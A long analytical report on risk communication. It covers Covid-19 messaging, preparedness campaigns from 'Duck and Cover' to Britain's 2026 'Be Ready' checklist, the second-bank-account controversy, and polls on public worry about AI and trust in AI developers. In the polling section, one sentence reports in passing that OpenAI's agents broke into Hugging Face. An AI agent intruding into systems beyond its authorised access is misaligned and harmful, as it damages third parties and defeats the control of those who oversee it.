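The evidence about rule-breaking is more direct. On 22 May 2020 newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled across England during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, tracked confidence in government day by day in a survey of about 40,000 people. Confidence fell sharply in England after the reports, but people in Scotland and Wales did not lose confidence in their own governments in the same way. The timing and the difference between nations make it likely that much of the fall was caused by the scandal, a problem that better wording could not have fixed.

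Later studies also suggest that trust matters. *Exploring the Relationship Between Conspiracy Theory Beliefs and Adherence to Government Guidelines* concludes that mistrust of traditional information sources did most to weaken people's response to official guidance. The review *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* finds that admitting uncertainty and involving trusted local people appear to work better than only correcting factual errors.

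Clarity matters as well. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% thought key information was missing. These figures can't show that clearer messages would have changed many minds, because they cover only hesitant people, and people don't always know why they hold an attitude.

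Comparing countries is a difficult way to find out which messages worked, because countries entered the pandemic with different levels of trust. According to *Perceptions and attitudes towards Covid-19 vaccines*, places where more than 80% of people accepted the vaccines tended to be Asian countries with strong trust in central government, such as China, South Korea and Singapore. Good messages may have added to that trust, or people may have believed the messages because they already trusted the government.

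Governments also issued messages alongside laws, fines and sick pay, so comparisons can't easily isolate the effect of the messages. Governments usually issue stricter messages when deaths are rising, so strict messages can be associated with more deaths without causing them. Even the four nations of the United Kingdom are hard to compare over "stay alert", because England relaxed its rules when it changed the slogan, and the Cummings story broke 12 days later.

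### Advice that has to change

The swine flu programme and the first advice on masks had a common flaw, in that officials didn't say what would make them change their minds. People can accept a revision more easily if they knew in advance that it might come and what it would depend on. In February 2020 an official might have written:

> Hospitals are short of medical masks, so please leave those for staff. We do not yet know whether masks help in shops or on buses. Scientists are studying whether people without symptoms can spread the virus. If they can, we will ask everyone to cover their nose and mouth with cloth when near others. On Friday we will report what we have learned.

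With its April recommendation, CDC would then have been carrying out a plan that people had already heard. A drawback of the message is that some readers would have bought medical masks as soon as they learned that masks might help.

In December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. tested this kind of preparation in an experiment with 2,165 people. They gave participants projections of a vaccine's effectiveness and safety, with or without stating the uncertainty, and then an update that was worse than the original estimates but just inside the stated range. Admitting uncertainty at the start did little harm and partly protected people's confidence when the bad news came. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) found a similar pattern in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. In their experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, playing down the uncertainty of Covid-19 forecasts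 could win support at first, but later reversals could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science.

Frequent changes in advice can confuse people even when each change is justified. Someone who hears the news once a week may remember an old rule or combine parts of two. *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19* (Rebekah Nagler and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly three-quarters of Americans surveyed in April 2020 had recently heard conflicting information about the disease. Much of this came from politicians and experts who disagreed with each other. A listener may not distinguish such disagreement from one agency explaining why it has changed its advice.

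Officials can also mislead the public by expressing more uncertainty than the evidence supports. In 2025 the CDC changed its public information on vaccines and autism from a statement of scientific consensus to one that stressed uncertainty, although the research was fairly clear. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of this information. Even subtle changes in wording could significantly affect how people saw vaccines and the authorities.

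Officials can reduce the confusion by separating updates from instructions. They might report new findings every day but change the instructions only when the difference matters, and then say which old one no longer applies. If a cyberattack stopped card payments, for instance, officials could report each day how many shops were accepting cards again. They could keep telling people to use cash and not to repeat failed payments until engineers had confirmed that the system was recording payments correctly, and they could announce that condition on the first day.

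## Household preparedness campaigns and the advice on AI-enabled cyberattacks

People can cope with a failure of card payments more easily if they have set aside some cash. Governments have given households this kind of advice since the early Cold War, when the danger was nuclear attack. Several now list cyberattacks among the emergencies to prepare for, and in Britain, ministers have also linked the advice to AI.

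### From fallout shelters to three days of water

In *Duck and Cover*, a film the US government made for schools in 1951, a cartoon turtle taught children to drop down and cover their heads when they saw the flash of an atomic bomb. *Protect and Survive*, a 1980 British Home Office booklet for adults, told families to lean doors against an inside wall as a fallout shelter and to store enough food and water for 14 days.

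Critics said that such advice made an unsurvivable war look manageable. The historian E. P. Thompson argued in *Protest and Survive* (1980), a pamphlet replying to the British booklet, that civil defence helped people accept the idea of fighting a nuclear war. The criticism is fair for anyone close to an explosion, and no family could store enough food to outlast the collapse of farming and medicine. Further away, however, flying glass would cause many of the injuries. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, about 1,500 people sought medical help, mostly for cuts from broken windows. One teacher had told her pupils to get under their desks, and they escaped unhurt.

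A writer can avoid Thompson's charge by saying which threats the advice does not help with. A leaflet that offered stored water as preparation for both an attack on a water company and a loss of control over AI would deserve the same criticism, because the water would help only with the attack. One British official, aware of this history, told the Financial Times that the 2026 campaign "won't be anything like 'duck and cover'", as Midlane (2026) reports in *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food*.

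Sweden revived the household brochure in 2018, when its civil contingencies agency mailed *If Crisis or War Comes* to about 4.8 million homes. In November 2024 the agency sent out a longer edition that gave more space to war and advised people to be able to manage for at least a week. Both editions said that Sweden would not surrender if attacked and that any report to the contrary would be false. That warning prepares people for forged messages such as a fake video from March 2022, in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. AI has since made such videos easier to produce.

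In 2025 the European Commission told EU citizens to keep a 72-hour kit with food, water, cash and power banks, according to *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home* (2026). In a January 2026 Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Emergency Preparedness*, a British member of parliament said the Dutch government had recently sent a 33-page booklet to every home. She pointed out that not everyone will look at a government website.

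### Whether households changed what they did

The number of brochures a government delivers doesn't show whether anyone stored water. Some of the better evidence on whether people act comes from earthquakes. In September 1990, newspapers around San Francisco carried an insert in which scientists explained that another damaging earthquake was likely and how to prepare. *The Role of Searching in Shaping Reactions to Earthquake Risk Information* (Dennis Mileti and JoAnne DeRouen Darlington, 1997) reports a survey of residents conducted afterwards. Many said they had prepared further, especially those who had looked for more information. But a destructive earthquake had struck the region less than a year before the insert appeared, so its readers needed little persuading.

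Michele Wood and colleagues (2012) surveyed American households in general for *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*. People had prepared more if they had received advice on specific actions and had seen others take them. A single survey can't establish which came first, since people who are already preparing may be more likely to notice their neighbours' preparations. Still, the finding suggests that a campaign should show ordinary people storing supplies and spend less time describing the danger.

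Britain has had a preparedness website since May 2024. In June 2026, a House of Lords committee asked how ready the public was. Nancy Hey of Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, answered using the foundation's international poll with Gallup. According to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Britain's resilience score had hardly changed over four rounds of the poll and ranked about 15th of 17 countries in northern and western Europe. Household planning was rising slowly. In the same answer, Hey gave two figures for the share of people with a plan, first a third and then 27%. The poll can't isolate the website's effect, but any effect was too small to change the country's overall position.

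Hey thought the obstacle was often practical, because most people in Britain have never needed an emergency plan and don't know what one involves. Past experience can also mislead people. In recent floods in Spain, she said, people went down to their basements because they remembered being told to do so in an earlier emergency.

Sales of tinned food, wind-up radios and torches rose sharply after the 2026 campaign launched, according to *Великобритания се готви за война и кризи*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg that drew on The Independent. The article gives no figures, and a few enthusiastic buyers could account for a week of brisk sales. People may also buy only some of what they need. Will Driscoll of the Institute for Government, a think tank, admits in *Action stations* (2026) that he bought batteries, candles and a power pack when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert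 in 2022, but never got round to buying food or water. A fair test of the campaign would check the same households' cupboards before the launch and a year later.

### The "Be Ready" campaign

The campaign followed the new edition of the National Risk Register, which the government published in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that the register added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure, police communications and national data infrastructure. Ministers attributed these additions partly to more sophisticated and widely available AI tools. The register also gained a category for "digital resilience failure", meaning a widespread breakdown of technology. In 2024, for example, a faulty CrowdStrike software update disrupted airlines, businesses and public services without any attack.

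Angela Eagle, then security minister, told the National Resilience Committee in July that the government didn't want to frighten people and would give them practical things to do. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had delayed the campaign's launch because he worried that it would make a gloomy start to his premiership, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026). When the advice appeared on 22 October, no minister was due to speak about it. The news had come out when journalists questioned Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, at the opening of a weapons factory. Critics called the quiet launch lacklustre, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026). A low-key launch reduces the risk of empty supermarket shelves, but fewer people hear the advice.

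The checklist covers three days without normal services. IBTimes UK lists three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking or refrigeration, a torch, a power bank, warm clothing, medicines, and cash in coins and notes. Because phones may not work, the checklist also includes a battery or wind-up radio for official news and important telephone numbers on paper. It advises parents who use formula to choose the ready-to-feed kind, because they may have no safe way to boil water for powder.

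Even this modest list is a burden for some households. Drinking water for a family of four comes to 36 litres, which weighs 36 kilograms and takes up storage space in a small flat. The government advises people to check what they already have, add items gradually during ordinary shopping and review them every six months. It also accepts that some households can't do everything.

People can check for free whether they are eligible for the Priority Services Register, which tells electricity, gas and water companies that a customer may need extra help when supplies fail. Households with a child under five qualify, for example. For someone who depends on electrical medical equipment, registering may help more than storing tinned food, because companies need to know who needs help in order to prioritise them.

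Streeting said the government wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed", as Clarke and Paul report in *Streeting urges households to stockpile for crisis as UK under threat*. The phrase is as vague as the pandemic slogan "stay alert", but it came with a checklist. He also said no specific incident or imminent threat had prompted the advice, according to Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*.

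The day before the campaign launched, researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that millions of websites use. Officials took 32 government services offline, and the government said the episode showed why people needed the campaign. Ministers had been planning the campaign for months, but people who heard about the two together could reasonably suspect that the flaws had prompted it.

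### What the campaign and ministers say about AI

An earlier government campaign dealt with flooding, fires and power cuts, and its *Campaign Toolkit* gave charities and other partners ready-made messages. The new campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready?* (2026), opens with "From severe weather to cyber attacks". That opening message doesn't mention AI, and none of the checklist supplies that news organisations list is specific to AI.

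The omission matters little in a power cut, but supplies don't protect people from deception. The UK Government warned in July that realistic AI forgeries were spreading false news faster and could reduce trust in public institutions.

Ministers themselves often talked about AI. In mid-October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called a major AI cyberattack on Britain inevitable (Ingham, 2026, *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*). Streeting said after the PHP outage that AI would make such incidents more common by making existing defences easier to get around. In November Narayan described a serious breach as "extremely likely" and said public bodies and firms were not ready for one (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*).

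These statements are hard to use without a timescale or a definition of a serious attack. Almost any attack in the next 20 years could prove "inevitable" right. Officials had put the likelihood of one particular attack, destructive malware in a water company's control systems, at 5–25%. That is consistent with Narayan's statements, because an attack of some kind is much more likely than any single scenario, but a listener who heard both "inevitable" and "5–25%" would struggle to reconcile them. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more specific, warning in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

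The PHP episode is also weaker evidence of AI attacks than it may seem. According to Clarke and Paul, AI agents first identified the flaw, and criminal hackers then tried to exploit it. This doesn't show that the criminals used AI, and finding flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

### The two bank accounts

In October 2026 Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks and other financial firms, suggested in an interview with The Times that people think about their own resilience. He asked whether they had more than one bank account and could manage if their only provider went down. The same idea attracted much more attention two months later.

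On 30 November Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told Parliament that attackers had got into the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials had taken the affected services offline, but McFadden said regular payments were still going out. He said the government believed AI tools had enabled the attack, though it was still investigating.

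Two days later, on 2 December, the BBC asked Narayan about protecting money from cyberattacks. He said British banks were among the best protected in the world, but that he had two bank accounts and "people might consider doing that as well", according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026). Downing Street then described this as his personal view. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, said it "isn't official government advice" and that families should decide what suited them, as LBC's *'It isn't official government advice'* reports.

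Listeners had therefore heard a regulator raise the idea, the minister responsible for AI recommend it and the prime minister's office disown it, but nobody had said it was wrong. An official could have tried to settle the matter by explaining when a second account helps and who can safely do without one.

A second account is useful only if it still works when the first one fails. Lloyds and Halifax, for example, belong to the same banking group, and related brands can share computer systems. LHV Bank advised customers to check whether a second bank shares a licence with their first, to choose a card from a different network, such as Mastercard instead of Visa, and to keep money in the second account. The advice is sound, though LHV could gain customers from it.

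If two unrelated banks each broke down on two random days a year, both would be down on the same day about once in 90 years. If the banks shared all their systems, a customer with an account at each would lose access to both on two days every year, the same as with only one account. Real banks fall between these cases, because separate banking groups may rent computers from the same cloud company or run the same vulnerable software. An ordinary outage at one bank is the easiest case to protect against, and the BBC reported that it was also more likely than a cyberattack.

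Different failures call for different backups.

| What fails | Second account in the same group | Funded account in a separate group | Cash at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank's systems | May fail too | Probably works | Works |
| One card network | Works with a card from another network | Works with a card from another network | Works |
| A shop's card terminals | No help in that shop | No help in that shop | Works if the shop can take it |
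| The system that pays benefits | Helps only if it already holds money | Helps only if it already holds money | Helps until it runs out |

The last row describes the department that attackers had just hit. If its payments had stopped, a claimant with two bank accounts would not have received that week's money in either. The advice suited a failure at a bank, but people asked for it because of news about the attack on the department.

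People who live in their overdraft have little to put in a second account and could pay charges on both. ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* also notes that many people struggle to keep enough money in one. Kroo Bank, which like LHV has a commercial interest, found that 58% of people aged 25 to 34 had at least two current accounts, compared with 37% of those aged 55 to 64. Its survey did not cover people over 64, so it left out most pensioners. The consumer group Which? suggests keeping a small amount of cash, which is more realistic for someone with no spare money, though even that may not be possible.

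The advice could also help fraudsters who ring people and offer to move their savings to a "safe account", because they can now say that a minister recommended having a second account. Anyone repeating the advice should add that a bank will never ring customers and ask them to transfer money for safety.

According to Global News, Narayan also recommended software updates and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Two-factor authentication is free, makes an individual's account harder to break into, and is as useful to someone in debt as to anyone else, but it doesn't keep a bank running.

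### Advice that travels without its reasons

The New York Sun reported that 33 countries on six continents were officially advising people to stockpile supplies because of conflict, cyberattacks and extreme weather, and that the list had grown in the previous week. Someone who saw only the number could easily conclude that the governments were all keeping the same approaching disaster secret.

The number of countries with preparedness campaigns has more ordinary explanations than a common new threat. Japan has long advised households to store food and water because of earthquakes, and the United States has run its Ready campaign since 2003, after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Governments also copy one another. Dan Jarvis, who was security minister when the British campaign began, said that it brought the country into line with European neighbours that already had a three-day message. Growth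 in the number of campaigns may therefore show only that the idea is spreading. To tell whether countries are responding to a common new threat, a reader would need to know when each one began, what it was preparing for and whether it had recently changed its advice.

People can read more into even a single country's campaign than it contains. The German site F-NEWS ran an article on the British checklist under the headline *Mobilmachung?* ("Mobilisation?"). *Mobilmachung?* explained that the campaign announced no call-up, but pointed out that Streeting had discussed the nation's store cupboards and opened a gun-barrel factory on the same day. Many people will have seen the headline but not the explanation.

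Officials can reduce such guesswork by giving reasons for their advice. The PoliticsHome opinion article *The public want the full truth about the threats they face* (2026) argued that half-truths risk doing more harm than good. Sam Wise, a strategist at the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, had told the Lords committee in June that people had become good at spotting a narrative and wanted more of the underlying facts. Hey agreed that people could handle detail, as long as they also learned what they could do about the danger. More information won't persuade someone who assumes that officials are lying, but it gives everyone else facts they can check.

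Two American statements issued on 2 December 2026 caused a different sort of confusion, this time about encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The National Security Agency (NSA) said that recent discoveries by AI companies, together with progress in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that advances in AI did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

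ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as a disagreement between agencies, but the NSA had signed both statements. Both can be true because they concern different periods. Spies may copy encrypted files now and wait until they can read them, so a secret that has to last 20 years can already be at risk while today's card payments remain safe. The NSA was also writing mainly for people who run sensitive government systems. It isn't clear how serious the new weaknesses are. AI companies had reported them to the government privately, and an official would not name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

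The public could not tell from the two phrases that the threat was mostly to long-lived secrets. The joint statement could have included one more sentence explaining this and advising people at home to keep installing updates.

### Who should be responsible

The strongest complaint about the British advice is that it asks families to prepare while the companies and public bodies that run vulnerable systems, and the developers whose AI may help attackers, fail to do their own part. A household can't repair the software in a water company's control room. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said that families could stock up but asked what the government was doing about defence and cyberattacks. Neena Sharma, of the security company Filigran, found it funny that a country betting trillions on AI would tell its citizens to keep emergency money in a second account or go back to cash.

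The NCSC's warning supports part of this complaint. The agency blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses, and called for urgent investment. If underinvestment by organisations is a large part of the problem, households are spending time and money on a risk that others allowed to build up.

Officials reply that people can prepare while the government does its share. James Murray, the paymaster general, said the day after the launch that households could play their part but that government had to provide the right defences. Jarvis argued that people who can look after themselves for three days leave emergency services free to help those who can't. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced government measures ten days before the campaign began. Narayan said that "each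 of us has to take a degree of responsibility".

Jarvis's argument is the most convincing of these because it would hold even if every company had excellent security. Storms would still cut off power, and a fire crew can reach only a limited number of homes in a night. Murray's answer is less complete. He added that the government was focusing heavily on military capability, which does little to make a water company replace old software.

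The complaint also matters because people may hear the advice as officials avoiding responsibility. Hey told the Lords committee that people in Britain are especially likely to see resilience as the job of national and local government, but have little confidence that either is ready. Wise said that people found it empowering to take over responsibility when the change was handled well, but that "when handled poorly, it feels like you are dodging responsibility". He cited research by the company Early Studies in which the share of people who thought government messages were a genuine attempt to keep the public safe fell from about 52% to 31%, while the share who thought officials were trying to protect themselves from blame rose from 43% to 57%. He didn't explain in his evidence how the company had chosen its respondents, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

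A government can answer this suspicion by telling people what others will do while households live off their supplies. Alfred Malmros, a co-founder of Early Studies, said Swedish officials had won trust at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic by announcing that they already had a plan. The "Be Ready" home page says being ready for three days helps people to manage "while support reaches those in need". A family without running water would want to know who is bringing water, where to collect it and what the water company must do if it hasn't arrived by the fourth day.

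## Surveys of what different audiences believe about AI and want to know

A council writing about AI would want to know what its residents believe and whether they have acted on those beliefs. Recent surveys cover these questions separately. Most of the large polls on AI come from the United States and record how people feel about the technology. The British government has asked in detail how people prepare for emergencies, but not about AI.

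### How worried people are

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the "more concerned" share at 37% in 2021 and 52% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 (38%) and 2023 (52%), after the launch of ChatGPT. The share has barely moved since, although AI systems have become far more capable.

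Fear that AI could threaten humanity also looks stable. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the share was about the same in August 2025. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several researchers warned publicly of extinction. Those events seem to have changed few people's answers, though they may have made those already worried more certain.

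Differences between poll results on AI risk can reflect the questions asked rather than a change in public worry. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. The pollsters asked different questions, and a person can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

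Two polls from early 2026 show how much the answer options matter. In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and let them say they were not sure. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Fox News asked voters much the same question in January.

| Answer | Fox News, January | Pew, February |
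|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 59% | 63% |
| About the right pace | 33% | 19% |
| Too slowly | 6% | 2% |
| Not sure | At most 2% | 16% |

The share who thought AI was moving too fast was similar in both polls, but far fewer people called the pace about right when they could say they were not sure. Many people who seem content with the pace may have no view. Pew also included people who don't vote, which could explain part of the difference. In October an Associated Press-NORC poll again found 64% saying "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), so that finding is fairly solid.

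American figures are a poor guide to opinion in other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 34% of respondents across 25 countries were more concerned than excited. The share was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

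### What people expect to go wrong

Worries about jobs come up most often. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, many more than saw it as a threat to humankind. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs within ten years. A household leaflet can do little about job losses or a threat to humankind. It is better suited to two other common worries, privacy and the misuse of AI, because people can take precautions against stolen passwords and fraudulent calls. Pew found that 71% of Americans thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

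In Pew's February survey, 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Householders made a similar distinction between radon in general and radon in their own homes. More people were unsure about AI's effect on themselves (19%) than on society (13%), so part of the gap may reflect uncertainty rather than optimism. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic on both questions, even though younger people use chatbots more.

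Other polls measure what people want done about AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners can use these results, but people writing preparedness messages learn little from them, because a voter can hold a firm view on superintelligence without knowing that a familiar voice on the phone may be fake.

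People can be worried about AI without understanding it. When a pollster asks whether AI threatens human survival, some respondents will be considering that danger for the first time. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but it did not test what they knew. Using a chatbot to plan meals could make someone feel knowledgeable without teaching them what an AI agent can do to a company's network. The open interviews used in the mental models approach would be a better test of understanding than a poll, and so would asking people what they would do in a particular situation.

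Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is only one person, and a poll would have recorded just his worry. But his answer combines a serious threat with no sense of efficacy, which in Witte's model leads people to deny or avoid the danger.

### How prepared British households are

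The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned 10,791 adults online between 27 February and 11 May 2026, several months before the "Be Ready" campaign. Only 13% felt their household was largely or totally prepared for an emergency, while 50% felt slightly prepared or not at all.

The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026) asks about 15 kinds of emergency, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as energy, health or finance, but it doesn't ask about AI. Of the respondents, 42% thought such an attack was likely to affect their local area within two years, up from 39% in 2025. Some of them may have had AI in mind, but it's not possible to tell how many from their answers. When the Cabinet Office invited comments on the 2025 survey, one suggestion was to add AI risk.

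Most respondents (84%) said it was important for the government to tell people how to prepare. Some of them may not have wanted more information, since people can think this advice important and already know it. Only 23% said that not knowing enough about what to do might stop them preparing further, while 29% said they didn't have the money and 25% didn't want to throw away out-of-date supplies.

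Most people also believed that preparation works, with about 74% agreeing that people could take effective actions and 61% thinking they were capable of taking action themselves. A campaign that aimed only to persuade people that preparing is worthwhile would repeat what most of them already think. But the statements covered emergencies in general, and people might be less confident about one involving AI.

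People are also unreliable judges of their own supplies. When the researchers asked respondents to tick what they had at home, 37% ticked enough bottled water for three days, which the questionnaire defined as at least nine litres per person. When the researchers later asked how many litres they had, only 4% had enough for the size of their household, so roughly nine in ten of those who ticked the box seem to have been mistaken. For food, 60% said they had a three-day supply that needed no cooking, but 85% said they had a three-day supply when the question didn't mention cooking. The second answer could have included rice and dried pasta, and only 19% of households had a camping stove to cook them on.

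A few of the other answers are more useful than the overall feeling of preparedness for judging readiness for an attack that disrupted payments and phones. Sixty percent of homes had at least £10 in cash per person, but only 29% of people had important telephone numbers on paper and 23% had a radio that would work without mains power. About half (49%) used two-factor authentication on at least one important online account. These figures are also self-reported, and an online survey misses people who rarely use the internet.

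### Who finds it hardest to prepare

The most detailed comparison between groups uses the previous year's answers. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025* compared people by age, occupation, disability and other characteristics, holding the other characteristics constant in each comparison.

People aged 65 and over owned more emergency supplies than any younger group, yet they were the least likely to remember seeing advice in the past year. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely to remember advice than those aged 35 to 64, but owned fewer supplies than those over 45. People may build up supplies more through decades of running a household than through a year of seeing government posts on social media.

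Households whose main earner was unemployed or in semi-skilled or unskilled manual work had fewer supplies than all other households, and people in them felt less capable of preparing. Disabled people and those with long-term health conditions also felt less capable and less informed about national plans, and were more likely to say they could not afford to prepare. Government information was more important to them than to other people. People living alone also had fewer supplies, although they were more likely to have seen advice.

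The 2025 analysis used occupation instead of income because the survey did not measure income. The 2026 questionnaire added a question on how well people were managing financially. Neither survey recorded who rents, so they cannot show whether tenants prepare less than owners. The nearest evidence on housing is that 18% of respondents in 2026 said they lacked space to store supplies.

### What each audience has to decide

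Age and income partly show who needs help, but planners also have to know what each audience will do with the information. The surveys measure where ordinary households hear advice and whether self-employed people receive any. For the other audiences, planners have to infer what they need and how to reach them from the work they do.

| Audience | Decision | What they need to know | Usual source |
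|---|---|---|---|
| Households | What to keep at home, and which calls to trust | Which services could fail, and how to check a caller | Social media, broadcasters, government websites |
| People at higher risk | Whether they can manage at home without power or care | How long medicines and equipment will last, and who will help | Doctors, pharmacists, carers, utility companies |
| Small firms | How to keep trading and whether to pay an invoice | How to restore records and confirm a request for money | Banks, accountants, trade associations |
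| Infrastructure operators | What to repair, disconnect or run by hand | Which flaw attackers are using, and signs that they are inside | NCSC, regulators, software suppliers |
| Health workers | When to stop relying on a system | Which tools use AI, how they fail and what replaces them | Employers, professional bodies |
| Teachers | Whether the school can open, and what to tell pupils | How to reach parents and deal with faked images of pupils | Head teachers, education departments |
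| Journalists | Whether a claim is true and how to describe it | Whether something happened in a test or outside one, and who checked | Press offices, news agencies, independent experts |
| Local responders | Where to send people and supplies | Which services depend on the one that failed | Local resilience forums, central government |

In the invented attack on Northmere's waterworks, residents need to know that they can't drink the water and where to collect bottled water. The engineers need to know which control software the attackers entered, which would be useless to residents and could help someone attack another town. A kidney clinic uses large amounts of purified water, so it needs to know about the chemicals before its first patient arrives. A reporter who wants to call it an "AI attack" needs to know whether investigators have any evidence that the attackers used AI.

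Advice also needs to go through channels that each audience already uses. Only 23% of the public remembered seeing any preparedness advice. Of those who did, 28% had seen it on a government website, 28% in traditional media and 28% on social media accounts outside government. Small businesses may be harder to reach, since just 15% of 1,131 self-employed people had seen advice on preparing their business for disruption. Banks and accountants could include such advice in correspondence that small business owners already read.

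A channel that works well for professionals can be useless for the public. Responders in England and Wales know local resilience forums well because the forums bring together councils, emergency services and health services to plan for emergencies. But 73% of people there had never heard of them, so if a leaflet referred residents to their forum, many would probably have to look up what it was.

### Whether people believe AI developers

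Developers know their own models best, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) calculated net trust, the share who trust someone to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. Net trust was +16 for respondents themselves, +7 for family members, +5 for friends and −14 for AI companies. News organisations (−22) and the federal government scored lower than AI companies.

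Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions than in governments or large technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest.

These questions are about conduct, which isn't quite the same as credibility. Someone who thinks a company is reckless may be more inclined to believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous, while others will hear the admission as a sales pitch. Polls on responsible use can't show which reaction people would have.

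Sceptics in an AFP report published by Gulf News say that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are both expected to sell shares to the public. Others say that talk of extinction draws attention away from job losses and discrimination. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. For example, if a law required expensive safety tests, a large developer could afford them more easily than a new competitor.

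In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its products as the work of geniuses whom outsiders can't question. He says the companies have promoted this story so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

Some researchers have risked their own money over their concerns about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which normally means giving up the shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly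 believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

The resignations are good evidence that not every warning is marketing, because someone trying to raise the value of a company's shares would be unlikely to leave before his own had vested, as Coxon did, or to risk losing them, as Kokotajlo did. They don't rebut Ball's argument, since he already accepts that people in the industry may be sincere. They also don't show that the estimates are accurate. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Australia, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific", and being willing to lose money for a belief doesn't provide the data needed to calculate a reliable probability.

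The companies' conduct is mixed evidence of their sincerity. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, a delay that a company interested only in publicity would avoid. Anthropic, however, dropped a promise to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious competitors would otherwise take the lead. Critics and supporters can disagree about whether that decision reflects self-interest or a sincere judgement about competition.

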